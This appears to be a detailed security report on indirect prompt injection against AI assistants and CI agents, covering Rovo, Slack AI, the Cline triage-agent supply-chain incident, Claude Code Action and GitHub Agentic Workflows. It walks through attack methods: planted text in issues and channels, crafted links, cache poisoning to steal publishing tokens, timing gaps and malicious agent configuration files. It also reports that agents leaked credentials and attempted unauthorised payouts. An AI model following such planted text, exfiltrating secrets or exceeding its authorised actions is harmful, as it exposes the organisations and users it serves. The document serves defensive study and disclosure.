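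Atlassian's *Manage web access for Rovo* now describes two switches, both on by default. "Web access" controls whether Rovo can open public web pages, "Web search" controls whether it can search for them, and an administrator must turn on the first before the second. PromptArmor's attack exploited this distinction. The page is undated and doesn't mention the attack, so it is unclear from the page whether Atlassian added the broader switch in response. PromptArmor tested only the search switch. Turning off web access ought to remove the tool the attack used, but it would also stop Rovo from reading a supplier's public documentation. Atlassian warns that even this may not block a connected tool.

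PromptArmor reported the problem to Atlassian on 23 May 2026. Atlassian acknowledged the report and assigned a case number two days later. PromptArmor followed up in June and late July, says it heard nothing more, and published its report, warning that Rovo was still vulnerable. On 8 August, The Hacker News found no update to the report and could not confirm a fix. PromptArmor had also noticed that Rovo displays images from web addresses in its own answers, a route GitLab had closed more than a year earlier. It did not demonstrate a complete attack using this route.

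### A link that wrote the user's question

Two days after PromptArmor's report, the data security company Varonis published a different way to make Rovo send data out. Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) describes how an attacker could put a question in a link to Rovo's chat page and send the link to an employee. One click opened the page and made Rovo run the question, search with the employee's permissions and use its browsing functions to pass the results on. The report on the security platform Bugcrowd includes a test that leaked a private key for a software service from a Confluence page, and others that reached data in Jira and connected Microsoft applications.

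In this attack, the planted text reached Rovo as the invoker's own request, not as content Rovo came across while working. A filter that screens documents from outsiders would not have examined it. Even a system that accepted instructions only from the invoker would have followed it, because the platform had attributed the attacker's words to the invoker. Varonis found no warning, no request for confirmation and no mark on the session to show that the text had come from a link.

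This mistake about authorship occurred at a specific point in the software, where Atlassian could correct it. *One-Click Data Exfiltration via rovoChatPrompt URL Parameter (Confluence / Rovo)*, by the researcher loacker, dates the report to 4 November 2025, its acceptance and a $6,000 reward to 6 January 2026, and a fix on Atlassian's servers to 8 July, eight months after the report. Crafted links no longer make Rovo carry out instructions automatically. The fix does not cover files that users upload deliberately, because they want Rovo to read them. PromptArmor still described Rovo as vulnerable four weeks after the link fix.

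Neither company reported an attack on a real organisation. Both attacks could reach only what the person using Rovo could open, but many employees can open a great deal. Rovo is on by default for Atlassian's Standard, Premium and Enterprise plans. Varonis counts more than 50 outside platforms that customers can connect to it, and advises disconnecting the ones nobody needs and keeping legal, financial and personnel records out of Rovo's reach. This reduces the possible loss but also limits the questions Rovo can answer.

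Administrators who want to go further can block Rovo for particular applications. However, The Hacker News found in Atlassian's documentation that on a site with several Jira-family applications, Rovo's search and chat remain available as long as any one of them has Rovo enabled.

### Slack AI and search that respected permissions

An earlier dispute, from August 2024, was about whether an assistant can be at fault when it has read only what it was allowed to read. Slack is a workplace messaging service owned by Salesforce. Its messages are organized into private channels, which only members can read, and public channels, which are open to everyone in the company's workspace. Slack AI answered questions by searching the messages that the person asking was allowed to see, including those in public channels the person had never joined or heard of.

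PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes an attack on an employee who keeps a secret key in a private channel with no other members. An attacker in the same workspace creates a public channel, invites nobody and posts a message containing instructions for Slack AI. When the employee later asks Slack AI for the key, the search finds both messages and passes them to the model. The answer shows a false error message with a link whose address contains the key. If the employee clicks the link, the key is sent to the attacker's server.

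PromptArmor reported this on 14 August. After a few days of questions, Slack replied on 19 August that the evidence was insufficient. It said it was "intended behavior" that all members of a workspace can search and view messages in public channels, whether or not they have joined them.

Slack's reply was correct about who could read what. The employee could have found the attacker's message with an ordinary search, because public channels exist so that people can find discussions they were not part of. The attacker never gained permission to open the private channel. Slack was also responding to a particular video, and it said the information requested there had been posted in a public channel. If so, PromptArmor had shown a search engine returning a public message to someone entitled to read it.

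PromptArmor complained that an attacker who could not see the key, and did not need to know where it was, still determined what Slack AI did with it. A rule about who may read a message can't capture this problem, because the same employee could read both the public message and the private one, and the harm came from combining them. The answer's label should have restricted it to the employee because it contained private data, but someone without access to that data chose where it went. Willison (2024), in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection*, took Slack's reply as a sign that the company did not yet understand the nature and severity of the problem.

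Slack's argument does count against one possible remedy, which is to have Slack AI search only the channels that the employee had joined. This would have excluded the attacker's one-member channel, but employees would have lost answers from every discussion they don't follow. The attacker could also have posted the same message in a busy channel that the employee had joined. More colleagues would probably have noticed it there, but Slack AI would have had no more reason to ignore it.

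PromptArmor published its findings on 20 August, and Slack deployed a patch the same day. Slack (2024) said that a malicious person with an account in the same workspace could, "under very limited and specific circumstances", phish users for certain data. It said it had no evidence that anyone had gained unauthorised access to customer data. The attack did require the attacker to have an account and an employee to click a link. Slack did not say what the patch changed, so it could have been the search, the instructions to the model or the display of links. Slack also did not directly confirm to SC Media, for its article *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing*, that this was PromptArmor's issue, although the dates and the description fit.

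Slack AI also began drawing on uploaded files on the day of PromptArmor's first report. PromptArmor had already finished testing, but it expected the same attack to work through a document that an employee downloads and shares in good faith. The attacker would then not need an account, which was one of the two conditions in Slack's defence.

### Text the invoker never sees

The administrator in the ServiceNow case and the support engineer in the Jira case each chose the ticket that the assistant would read, so they could have looked at it first. The Slack employee only asked a question, and the search software selected the text. An attacker in the Slack case can write something that the search will match to a question people are likely to ask, then wait for someone to ask it, without having to get a particular person to open a particular page.

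The employee would also have had trouble working out afterwards what had happened. Slack AI's answer cited the private channel but not the attacker's message, which also did not appear on the first page of ordinary search results. In a second demonstration, a planted message produced a phishing link in a summary of a manager's messages, and Slack AI did cite the planted message. PromptArmor concluded that the citations were fairly unpredictable. With Rovo, a user who reopened the chat saw suggested changes to their tickets but no trace of the request that had sent the data out.

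Atlassian recommends that people verify Rovo's answers by checking the sources included with each response. This helps catch factual errors, because readers can see whether a cited page supports a statement, but it offers little protection against a source that influenced the answer and isn't listed. Since the search software supplies the passages to the model, it could list all of them with their authors, not just the ones the model cites. That list would often be long, and most of its entries would have contributed nothing to the answer.

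Such a list would help more if the user saw it before the data left. Slack AI's link sent no data until the employee clicked it, so an unfamiliar colleague's name beside a request to log in again might have been enough warning. Rovo, however, sent the tickets out before the user had an answer to check.

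## The Cline incident: an issue-triage agent that anyone could start

The attacks on GitHub, ServiceNow and Rovo were demonstrations, but in February 2026 an unknown party published an altered version of Cline, an open-source coding assistant with more than five million installations. The attacker most likely got in through an AI agent that read bug reports. Developers use Cline as a code editor extension or as a command-line program installed from npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages.

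On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added a workflow to their public GitHub repository that ran Anthropic's Claude on every new issue to analyse the report and post a first response. *Clinejection*, by the security researcher Adnan Khan (2026), describes the workflow's flaws. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent by opening an issue, because the maintainers had used a setting that admits people without write access. The workflow copied the issue's title directly into the prompt. The agent could also run shell commands and edit files, which it did not need to do for triage.

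In the GitHub and Jira demonstrations, a stranger wrote the text but someone with more authority started the assistant. At Cline, a stranger did both. This makes the agent a confused deputy even by Siu and colleagues' narrow definition, which requires whoever starts the agent to lack permission for the action.

Khan tested the flaw in a copy of the repository, using his own API key. Claude Opus 4.5 ran his code in every attempt, though he doesn't say how many he made.

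### A restricted token and a shared cache

Cline had taken one sensible precaution by limiting the triage job's GitHub token to reading the repository and writing to issues. Any GitHub user can already read a public repository and comment on its issues, so the token gave a stranger little extra access. The only valuable secret the agent could reach directly was the key for its paid use of Claude.

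But the token does not control a job's access to the cache that GitHub gives each repository. Jobs store files there, such as downloaded libraries, so that later jobs can reuse them. Any workflow that runs on the main branch can read from and write to the cache, even if its developers never set up caching.

A different workflow built and published a test version of Cline every night. It took libraries from the cache to save time, and it held the credentials for publishing to npm and two editor-extension marketplaces. Code running in the triage job could replace the cached libraries with altered ones, which the nightly job would then run with access to those credentials. GitHub does not let a job overwrite a cache entry, and the triage token could not delete one, but Khan found a way around these limits using GitHub's rule for discarding old entries.

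The nightly credentials were as powerful as the ones for regular releases. The two marketplaces tie a token to a publisher rather than to a single extension, and Cline published both versions of its extension under one identity. npm ties a token to a package, and both versions of the command-line program used the same package.

Access to the cache is a form of ambient authority, and a maintainer reviewing the token's permissions would not have seen it. Nothing checked the cached files that passed between the two jobs. If each file had carried an integrity label, the release job could have rejected files from a job that had read a stranger's text. Without labels, the safe choice is for a release job not to use the cache.

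### The report and the release

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the triage workflow |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw through GitHub's private channel and by email |
| 8 January to 7 February | Khan tries three more times and receives only a ticket number |
| 31 January to 3 February | Cline's nightly release jobs fail in an unusual way |
| 9 February | Khan publishes; within 30 minutes Cline removes the triage workflow and starts replacing credentials |
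| 10 February | An anonymous person emails Khan, claiming to hold working Cline credentials for npm and one marketplace; Khan forwards the claim to Cline |
| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has revoked all the old publishing tokens |
| 17 February, 11:26 UTC | An unknown party publishes version 2.3.0 of the command-line program on npm |
| 17 February, 19:23 UTC | Cline publishes a clean version, then marks 2.3.0 as deprecated and revokes the token |

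Cline's assurance of 11 February was wrong. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), its staff had deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. They checked npm's page for the organisation's tokens, which showed none active, but that page did not list the exposed token. Cline later told Khan that it should have investigated his warning more carefully.

Cline also required a maintainer to approve production releases, and it told Khan that this had reduced its exposure. But the rule applied only to Cline's own release process, and someone with the npm token could bypass it by publishing directly to the registry.

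### How the unknown party got the token

Cline has confirmed that the release used a token its staff had failed to revoke, and Khan's test showed that a stranger could make the triage agent run code. How the token left Cline's systems has only been inferred.

The main evidence is the run of failures in the nightly jobs, which showed a telltale sign of a cache-altering tool that Khan had released publicly for research. He concludes that someone appears to have altered Cline's cache, but says it is unclear whether they got in through the triage workflow, which he calls "the most obvious path". When he published, he could not tell whether that person was an attacker or another researcher. The anonymous email adds some support, since its sender claimed to have working npm credentials a week before somebody used one.

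Some later accounts are less careful. Snyk's *How "Clinejection" Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states that an unknown actor exploited the same flaw eight days after Khan's disclosure, but Cline had removed the triage workflow by then. If the token was stolen through that flaw, someone took it before 9 February and kept it.

The inference is still reasonable, because the path was open for seven weeks and the failures happened during that time. But Khan does not identify any issue or log in which the agent followed planted text in Cline's own repository. The incident is therefore strong evidence that the configuration was dangerous, but weaker evidence that anyone attacked Cline through the agent.

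### Eight hours and about 4,000 downloads

The altered package was the current version for about eight hours. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026), an analysis from the security company StepSecurity, reports approximately 4,000 downloads. Automated build systems also download packages, so the number of affected people is probably lower.

The package's only change from the previous release was a script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent. Cline states on its website that its editor extensions, which most of its users use, were never affected. The company found no evidence that the release exposed user data, according to the AI Incident Database. Microsoft's threat intelligence team saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, The Hacker News reported in *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*.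 GitHub's advisory rates the incident as low severity.

Likhith considers the incident more serious, because OpenClaw runs permanently in the background with broad access to the computer, including its files and terminal, and stays installed after the user removes Cline. He also cites a critical flaw that let attackers take control of OpenClaw, but it affected older versions, and the script installed the latest one. Nobody has reported that the unknown party used the OpenClaw installations, so the low rating seems right for the harm done. It is a poor measure of the risk, because the unknown party could have used the same token to publish a program that stole passwords.

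### What Cline changed

Cline removed the AI workflows that handled issues and pull requests, stopped its publishing workflows from using the cache, and replaced its credentials. After the release it also stopped using a long-lived npm token. GitHub Actions now authenticates to npm for each release, and npm records which repository and build produced the package.

Removing the triage workflow is the only one of these changes that addresses who wrote the text the agent reads. It stops strangers' text from steering the triage agent by eliminating the agent, so Cline's maintainers also lost the automatic first response to bug reports, including reports from people they trust. Cline has said it is working on a safer design with stricter limits on privileges, which could restore some of those responses.

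The change to the cache protects the release credentials no matter who wrote the text an agent reads. Khan estimates that it adds a few minutes of build time. He also recommended removing the triage agent's shell and editing tools, and publishing nightly versions under separate names with their own credentials. Either measure would have limited the damage without anyone having to judge an issue's author.

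Likhith found that earlier legitimate releases had already used the new publishing method, and a registry record in Endor Labs' *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* shows a nightly build of the preceding version with the same kind of provenance. If the method was already in use, the benefit came from retiring the old token, which had remained valid alongside the safer method. Provenance records did help with detection. StepSecurity's monitor flagged version 2.3.0 within 14 minutes, partly because that version lacked one. They would not help against an attacker who controlled the nightly job, because the job could publish an altered package with a genuine record. The release job therefore still needs to avoid the shared cache.

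### Comment and Control

Other companies had made the same mistake as Cline. *PromptPwnd*, by Daelman of Aikido Security, had already described the pattern in automated jobs that use Claude Code, Gemini CLI, OpenAI Codex and GitHub's AI Inference. Aikido found it at five or more Fortune 500 companies and in Google's Gemini CLI repository, which Google patched within four days.

In April 2026 the researcher Aonan Guan, assisted by Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, disclosed an attack he named Comment and Control. It worked against agents from three vendors, all running on GitHub. Guan explains that in each case an outsider wrote text in an issue or pull request, and the agent leaked repository credentials. The credentials appeared on GitHub itself, in places such as comments and job logs.

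| Agent | Where the attacker wrote | Bounty | The vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | The title of a pull request | $100 | Rated the problem critical and blocked one of the agent's tools |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | An issue and its comments | $1,337 | Added warnings to the agent's instructions |
| GitHub's Copilot agent | Hidden text in an issue | $500 | Called it a known architectural limitation |

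According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, the source of these details, the first two agents started automatically. The Copilot attack needed someone at the project to assign the issue to the agent, so the person who started it was trusted but could not see the hidden instructions. Guan also got past three further protections that GitHub had added to Copilot, which filtered secrets out of the agent's environment, scanned its output for them and restricted its network access.

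None of the agents checked whether the author of the text was entitled to the credentials, or whether the agent was about to write somewhere public. The vendors' changes added neither check. Guan says Google's agent kept the same tools, and that the attack on Anthropic's agent would still work in principle with different wording, although he did not attempt a full bypass after the fix.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, none of the three vendors published an advisory or requested a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. This matters because many projects keep their workflows on a particular version of an agent until they have a reason to upgrade. An advisory would also have given maintainers a reason to check what their agents could reach, though it is arguably of limited use when no version removes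 the underlying weakness.

Anthropic did assign a CVE after a later report. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* covers research on Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex in the vendors' own repositories, presented at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. An issue on Anthropic's repository could lead its agent to run an attacker's code and reveal credentials. The vendors shipped similar default configurations to customers, who could be exposed in the same way.

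### How many repositories are exposed

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest search for vulnerable workflows, reported in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*. They collected 13,392 workflows that used a ready-made AI component, from 10,792 repositories. Their software traced whether an outsider's text could reach the model and then influence an action, and whether any check on the person starting the run would prevent this. After reviewing the results by hand, they confirmed 496 exploitable workflows (about 4%) in 440 repositories. They judged this from the workflow files and did not attack the repositories.

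In most of these workflows, the model could not act on its own. It returned text, such as a suggested label, and a script used that text to change something on GitHub. Removing the model's tools does not fully separate privileges if the next step uses the model's output without checking it. The consequences vary widely, and in some of the counted workflows an attacker could do little more than add a wrong label.

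The results also suggest that a component's default settings affect how often workflows are exploitable. GitHub's AI Inference component has no control over who may start it, and 393 of the 795 workflows that used it were exploitable. Claude Code Action, the component Cline used, normally admits only people with write access, and 13 of the 5,212 workflows that used it were exploitable. The two components do different jobs, so the default may not explain the whole difference. Still, a maintainer has to weaken Claude Code Action deliberately, as Cline did, but can leave AI Inference exposed by forgetting to add a check. Wang and colleagues analysed 1,033 AI components, and only 21 offered any control over who could start them.

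Wang and colleagues advise developers to keep issue text out of the prompt and give the agent only the issue's number, so that it fetches the text through a restricted command. But CyberScoop quotes Daelman, who tested Claude, as saying that where outsiders can start the agent, it is almost always possible to leak a privileged token, even if the agent gathers the text with its own tools. Restricting the command therefore probably helps more than changing how the agent receives the text.

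Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues (2026) published a later count, *GHAgentCI*, which covers more ways of running an agent, including direct commands that Wang and colleagues' sample left out. In early October 2026 they searched nearly 197,000 active repositories and found 9,265 current agent workflows, about a third of them for triage. Among workflows that start when someone opens an issue or posts a comment, 85% restrict who can start them, but only 19% state what the job's token may do. Cline had instead limited the token and let anyone start the workflow. The figures describe what the workflow files declare, and the researchers caution against reading them as a security assessment.

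An exposed workflow has not necessarily been attacked. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments, mostly from the year to September 2026, for hidden instructions to AI agents. They found 43 attacks, or about one in 3.3 million items. More than half were aimed at a project's own triage, review or build agents. One in five named the agent's real tools or output fields, so the writers of these had evidently studied the project's workflow. One attack was an apparently ordinary bug report in Google's Gemini CLI repository. It contained a hidden instruction for the agent that looks for duplicate issues to expose the job's access token.

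When Nakibly and Babo replayed the attacks offline against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. It carried out none once the researchers removed the hidden comments from the text. This defence is simple and has almost no effect on users, but it would not have protected Cline, where the danger was in an issue's title, which everyone can see. For the same reason, the 43 would not include an attack like the one Khan described, so the true number of attempts is probably higher.

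## Claude Code Action: checking who starts a run and who wrote the text

If Cline's maintainers had kept Claude Code Action's usual write-access requirement, strangers could not have started the triage agent just by opening an issue. But the requirement does not determine whose text the agent may follow once a trusted person starts it. When a maintainer asks Claude to fix a bug, strangers may have written the bug report and many of the comments under it.

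A project therefore has to authorise both the account that triggers a run and the text that the run reads. Anthropic has a strong check on the account but only partial checks on the text, and it added several of the text checks after researchers reported flaws in 2026.

### Who may start a run

Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions* describes two modes for Claude Code Action. In interactive mode, Claude starts when somebody mentions it in an issue, comment or review. In automation mode, the maintainers write a fixed prompt, and Claude starts whenever a chosen event occurs, such as a new issue. In both modes, the account that triggers an issue or pull request event must have write access and belong to a person, not a bot.

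Claude's permissions are separate from those of the person who started the run. By default, it acts through the Claude GitHub App, which an administrator installs on the repository and which can change code, issues, pull requests and workflow files. Several Anthropic products share the app, so it has more permissions than Claude Code Action needs, and GitHub doesn't let an administrator accept only some of them. An organisation that wants to grant fewer can create its own app with three permissions.

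Anthropic's *Security* document for the component calls the write-access requirement its "primary security mechanism", and there is a good case for it. Anyone with a GitHub account can usually open an issue on a public project, but only a few people can change its code. GitHub already keeps the list of those people, so the maintainers have nothing to set up. The check doesn't depend on Claude recognising an attack, and the people it admits could already change the code. The requirement is probably one reason Wang and colleagues found so few exploitable workflows among those that used the component. The main drawback is that bug reports from the public get no automatic answer, though a maintainer can still ask Claude to look at one.

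*Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026), published by GMO Flatt Security, found that until January 2026 the check let every GitHub App through without looking up the app's permissions. Anyone can create an app, and GitHub lets an app open issues on public repositories where nobody has installed it, so the check could pass an app that no administrator had approved. Interactive mode separately checked that the user was human, but automation mode did not.

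A stranger could therefore use an app to start Claude in automation mode and try to make it leak credentials, which the stranger could then exchange for the Claude GitHub App's own token. The component didn't check whether the app had any permissions in the repository. Anthropic used a similar workflow in the component's own repository, so an attacker could have altered the component and reached every project that depended on it. Anthropic fixed this within four days by requiring a human user in automation mode too. Maintainers can still choose to admit particular bots, but the component doesn't check those bots' permissions, so a maintainer who admits all bots again allows a stranger's app to start Claude.

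### Admitting people without write access

For projects that want to answer the public automatically, Anthropic offers the setting that Cline used. It lets either named users or everyone start a run, and it works only if the maintainers supply a token to replace the app's. Anthropic calls the setting risky and recommends it only for workflows with very limited permissions, such as one that can label issues but has no other write access.

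RyotaK considers even that too permissive. Permission to write to issues includes permission to edit or delete other people's issues. The job also holds the project's Anthropic API key, which would be valuable to an attacker. The component previously posted a summary of each run on a page that, for public projects, anyone could read, so an agent with almost no tools could still leak data.

Anthropic's own triage workflow let anyone start a run, as did the example workflow it published for others to copy. After RyotaK's report, Anthropic turned the public summary off by default and began removing credentials from the environment in which Claude's commands run. RyotaK has reported about 50 ways to get around Claude Code's permission system and run commands, and still advises against the setting that lets anyone start a run. That is one researcher's count, but it is a good reason not to rely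 on the permission system instead of checking who starts a run.

### Text that changes after the check

Even when an authorized person starts a run, Claude reads the discussion slightly later, because GitHub has to report the event and start a machine, and the component then has to fetch the text. Security engineers call this a gap between time of check and time of use.

| Order | Event | What the component should do |
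|---|---|---|
| 1 | A maintainer adds the label that starts the agent | Check the maintainer's access and record the time |
| 2 | Someone without write access edits the issue or adds a comment | Nothing yet, because the run is still starting |
| 3 | The component fetches the discussion for Claude | Leave out anything written or edited after step 1 |

If the component skips the last precaution, Claude acts on text from step 2 with the authority granted in step 1. BoostSecurity Labs' *Split-Second Side Doors* describes a May 2025 case involving GitHub's Copilot coding agent. After a maintainer assigned an issue to the agent, the issue's author had roughly three seconds to change it before the agent read it. The agent worked from a version the maintainer had not approved.

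RyotaK described a more serious version for Claude Code Action. An attacker with a token leaked from an open triage workflow could edit anyone's issues, including one in which a maintainer had just mentioned Claude. The action checked that the maintainer who opened the issue had permission, but not whether the text had changed since, so Claude would read the attacker's version. This second run had the Claude GitHub App's authority over code, so someone who began with no access could change the repository.

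Anthropic responded by changing the component, which now ignores issues and comments edited after the trigger. This inconveniences users very little, although Claude won't see an honest commenter's text if they correct a typo then.

Titles needed a different fix. A change in the *Claude Code Action* repository makes the component take the title from GitHub's original message about the event instead of fetching it afterwards. This is safer than comparing times, because the text and the authorisation arrive together. But it can't replace the cutoff, since GitHub's message doesn't include the earlier comments.

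### A cutoff tied to the wrong event

The cutoff works only if the component uses the correct time for the authorised event. In *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run*, an August 2026 report from the company CodeAnt, Jha found that the component could get this time wrong for runs started by a label. It checked the permissions of the person in the original event, but took the time from the newest matching label event in the issue's history, even if someone else had created that event.

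GitHub's triage role lets a collaborator comment and manage labels but not change code. Someone with this role could not start Claude, but could create a newer label event while a maintainer's run was starting. This moved the cutoff forward, so the run included a comment that the maintainer had no chance to see. The run could edit files and upload the result with the workflow's permissions.

Jha tested this in two stages. The first used the component's unmodified code for checking permissions, setting the cutoff and building the prompt, with simulated replies from GitHub. The late comment entered the prompt only when there was a newer event with the same label; a newer event with a different label had no effect. The second stage ran the agent's software on a local repository, with fake credentials and a local stand-in for the model. The maintainer asked the agent to copy a value from the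 discussion into a file, and the late comment supplied that value. The software saved and uploaded the file in all three runs with the newer event and in none of the matching runs without it.

These results show what the software lets through, not how a live model would behave, because the test used a stand-in for the model. But the comment contained no instruction, only a value that the maintainer had asked the agent to use. A filter for suspicious commands would not have caught it, and a model that refused every planted instruction would still have copied the value.

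The attack works only if the workflow starts on a label, a collaborator has the triage role, the timing is right and the late comment can affect the task. Many projects meet none of these conditions. Jha recommends requiring that the person in the label event be the person who passed the permission check. A better fix, according to Jha, is to keep a single record of the event from authorisation to execution. Until a fix arrives, a project can allow only people with write access to apply the label.

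### What the cutoff leaves in

With a correct cutoff, the trigger is somewhat like an endorsement, in which a trusted person raises the integrity label of someone else's content, because the maintainer could have read everything that existed when the run started. They may not have read all of a long discussion, though, and some of the text may be invisible on the page.

Anthropic's *Security* document covers both problems. The component strips HTML comments, invisible characters and other common ways to hide text, but Anthropic expects people to find new ones and advises maintainers to read the raw text of outside contributions before Claude does. Maintainers can also list the users whose comments Claude may see, a simple form of the author filtering in GitHub's Agentic Workflows. Without this optional list, Claude sees any stranger's comment posted before the trigger, because the write-access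 check doesn't filter comments.

### Files that configure the agent

A pull request can also contain files that change how the agent works. Tenable's *Anthropic Claude Code Action Runner Arbitrary Code Execution via Malicious MCP Server* reports that when a maintainer asked Claude to look at a pull request, the action downloaded the pull request's version of the project and worked inside it. It also loaded Claude's configuration from there, including a file listing MCP servers, and started those servers without asking anyone.

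The pull request's author could therefore run any program on the workflow's machine, with access to all the workflow's secrets. The check on who started the run passed because the maintainer had write access, but there was no check on whether the person who wrote the configuration was allowed to configure the agent. This attack didn't require Claude to follow planted text, so a model that resisted every prompt injection would not have prevented it.

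An automated reviewer on the bug-reporting platform HackerOne first dismissed Tenable's report as a configuration issue. Anthropic reopened it the same day with a low severity rating, which it later raised to medium. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-47751*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, the component now restores the configuration files from the project's own branch before Claude starts. This is a check on provenance, since outsiders can't change that branch without a maintainer's approval. A minor drawback is that a pull request that improves Claude's configuration has no effect on Claude until somebody merges it.

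Anthropic also publishes a lower-level component that neither restores the configuration nor checks who started the run. Developers who build on it have to add both protections themselves.

### A file-reading tool outside the sandbox

When a workflow admits people without write access, Claude Code Action automatically runs Claude's shell commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment with the credentials removed. On 5 June 2026, Microsoft reported that Claude's file-reading tool ran outside this sandbox, in the main program, where the credentials were still available.

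In Microsoft's lab test, a planted prompt led Claude to read the workflow's Anthropic API key with this tool and reveal it. The component did not check whether the tool should be able to open the system file that held the key. Claude's safety training and GitHub's scan for leaked secrets also failed to stop the leak. Anthropic then blocked the tool from opening several sensitive system files.

Microsoft tested a workflow that anyone could trigger, but the write-access check would not have removed the danger entirely, because a maintainer can start Claude on a stranger's issue. Microsoft recommends that an agent never meet all three conditions of Willison's lethal trifecta, and it widens the third to include changing things. A triage agent that reads public issues and adds labels already meets two of them. It is safe by this rule only if its tools can't reach the API key, and the sandbox had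 failed to keep the key from them.

The flaws found so far vary widely in severity and in how long they took to fix. The scores in the table use CVSS, a standard scale from 0 to 10.

| Mistaken assumption | Reported to Anthropic | Severity | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| An app that opens an issue is one an administrator installed | RyotaK, 12 January 2026 | 7.8, rated together with the next flaw | 16 January 2026 |
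| A trusted person's issue still contains that person's text | RyotaK, 17 January 2026 | 7.8 | Several rounds from February to April; fixed as of version 1.0.94 |
| A pull request's files can't configure the agent | Tenable, 12 February 2026 | 5.3 | Anthropic confirmed the fix on 24 March 2026 |
| Protecting shell commands protects the credentials | Microsoft, 29 April 2026 | Not given | 5 May 2026, in Claude Code 2.1.128 |
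| The newest matching label is the one that authorised the run | Jha, 5 August 2026, tested on version 1.0.185 | 7.5 | None confirmed as of 24 August 2026 |

Tenable lists 1.0.78 as the version that fixes the configuration flaw, while OSV's *GHSA-8q5r-mmjf-575q* (2026) lists 1.0.74. Projects that follow the component's current release received the fix automatically. Projects pinned to a specific version have to upgrade manually, and 1.0.78 is the safer minimum for this flaw.

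### Permission to use a tool and permission for a particular call

General agent toolkits have a similar problem one step later, when the agent acts. By default, the toolkits that Mellafe Zuvic audited limit which tools an agent can use (capability gating, in the study's terms) but don't check whether the values in each call are authorised (per-call authorisation). LangChain and LlamaIndex look up the tool by name and may check that the values have the right form, so an attacker's account number passes if it is well formed.

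To demonstrate this, Mellafe Zuvic wrote one fixed call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account, and sent it to a simulated payment system in two ways. Through LangChain's default path, the account changed. Through ScopeGate, a control that Mellafe Zuvic built, the same call failed. ScopeGate sits between the model and the tools and applies these rules in order:

1. The operator's policy must list the tool.
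2. Restricted values, such as the destination account, must be on the operator's list.
3. A payment must be a finite number between zero and a set ceiling.
4. Where the policy demands it, the call must come with a key that prevents the same action from running twice.

ScopeGate refuses any call that fails a rule or causes an error, and the model has no part in that decision. The policy also must not come from anything a model wrote, because the text that corrupted the call could then corrupt the policy too.

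ScopeGate refused all 48 hand-written unauthorised calls. These calls had exposed an error in an earlier prototype, which accepted a special "not a number" value as an amount. In a second test, an attacking model made 40 attempts and was given the reason for each refusal. ScopeGate refused all 29 unauthorised calls; nine other attempts were malformed and two were harmless. When Latam-GPT, a Latin American language model, acted as a payment agent, it attempted an unauthorised payout in all ten trials, and ScopeGate stopped every one.

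These results are better evidence that ScopeGate's code works than of how hard the problem is, since a program that compares an account with a list ought to refuse an account that isn't on it. It is harder to establish how often such a control blocks legitimate work. ScopeGate refused none of ten harmless calls, but ten calls are too few to show this. In practice, the rate depends on the list. A business that pays the same few suppliers could maintain one easily, while a support desk that refunds thousands of customers would need to draw it from its order records.

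The need for such a control also varies with the model. In a companion test of 27 models, Mellafe Zuvic disguised the attacks as part of the user's task. Cheaper models suited to high-volume work attempted the unauthorised action 60% of the time on average, compared with 19% for flagship models.

Anthropic has added a narrow check of this kind to Claude Code Action's triage workflow. RyotaK had found that a command for viewing issues could also send data to an outside server, so Anthropic wrapped it in a script that accepts only a single issue number. Neither this script nor ScopeGate checks who influenced the values in a call, so if a stranger's message leads an agent to pay the wrong one of two approved suppliers, ScopeGate allows the payment.

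## GitHub Agentic Workflows: filtering content by its author's standing

Claude Code Action passes Claude every comment that anyone posted before the trigger, unless the project's maintainers list whose comments to include. GitHub chose a stricter default for Agentic Workflows, its system for running AI agents in automated jobs. When an agent fetches issues and comments from a public repository, the system first removes text by people with no recognised role in the project, unless a maintainer has approved that text.

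GitHub (2026) opened the system as a public preview on 11 June, after a technical preview that began in February. Developers describe a task in ordinary language, and a compiler turns the description into a GitHub workflow. The agent, which can be Claude, Codex or Copilot, runs in a container with read-only permissions. It reaches GitHub through a gateway, a separate program that holds the credentials, runs the MCP server and filters what the server returns. GitHub designed the system on the assumption that an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't (*Under the hood*, 2026).

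GitHub calls the filter "integrity filtering." *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from the company's research group, GitHub Next, explains why the filter doesn't rely on spotting suspicious wording. Attackers can rephrase their instructions or split them across several fields, and maintainers have to keep adjusting a wording filter so that false alarms don't make it unusable. GitHub already records each author's relationship to a repository, and an attacker can't change that by rewriting a comment.

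### The five levels

The gateway gives every issue, pull request, comment and commit one of five levels. The table follows the reference documentation from GitHub.

| Level | What receives it |
|---|---|
| Merged | Merged pull requests, and commits on the project's main branch, whoever wrote them |
| Approved | Text by owners, members and collaborators; pull requests from a branch inside a public repository; everything in private repositories; text by trusted bots and listed users |
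| Unapproved | Text by past contributors and first-time contributors |
| None | Text by people with no earlier connection to the project |
| Blocked | Text by users the project has blocked |

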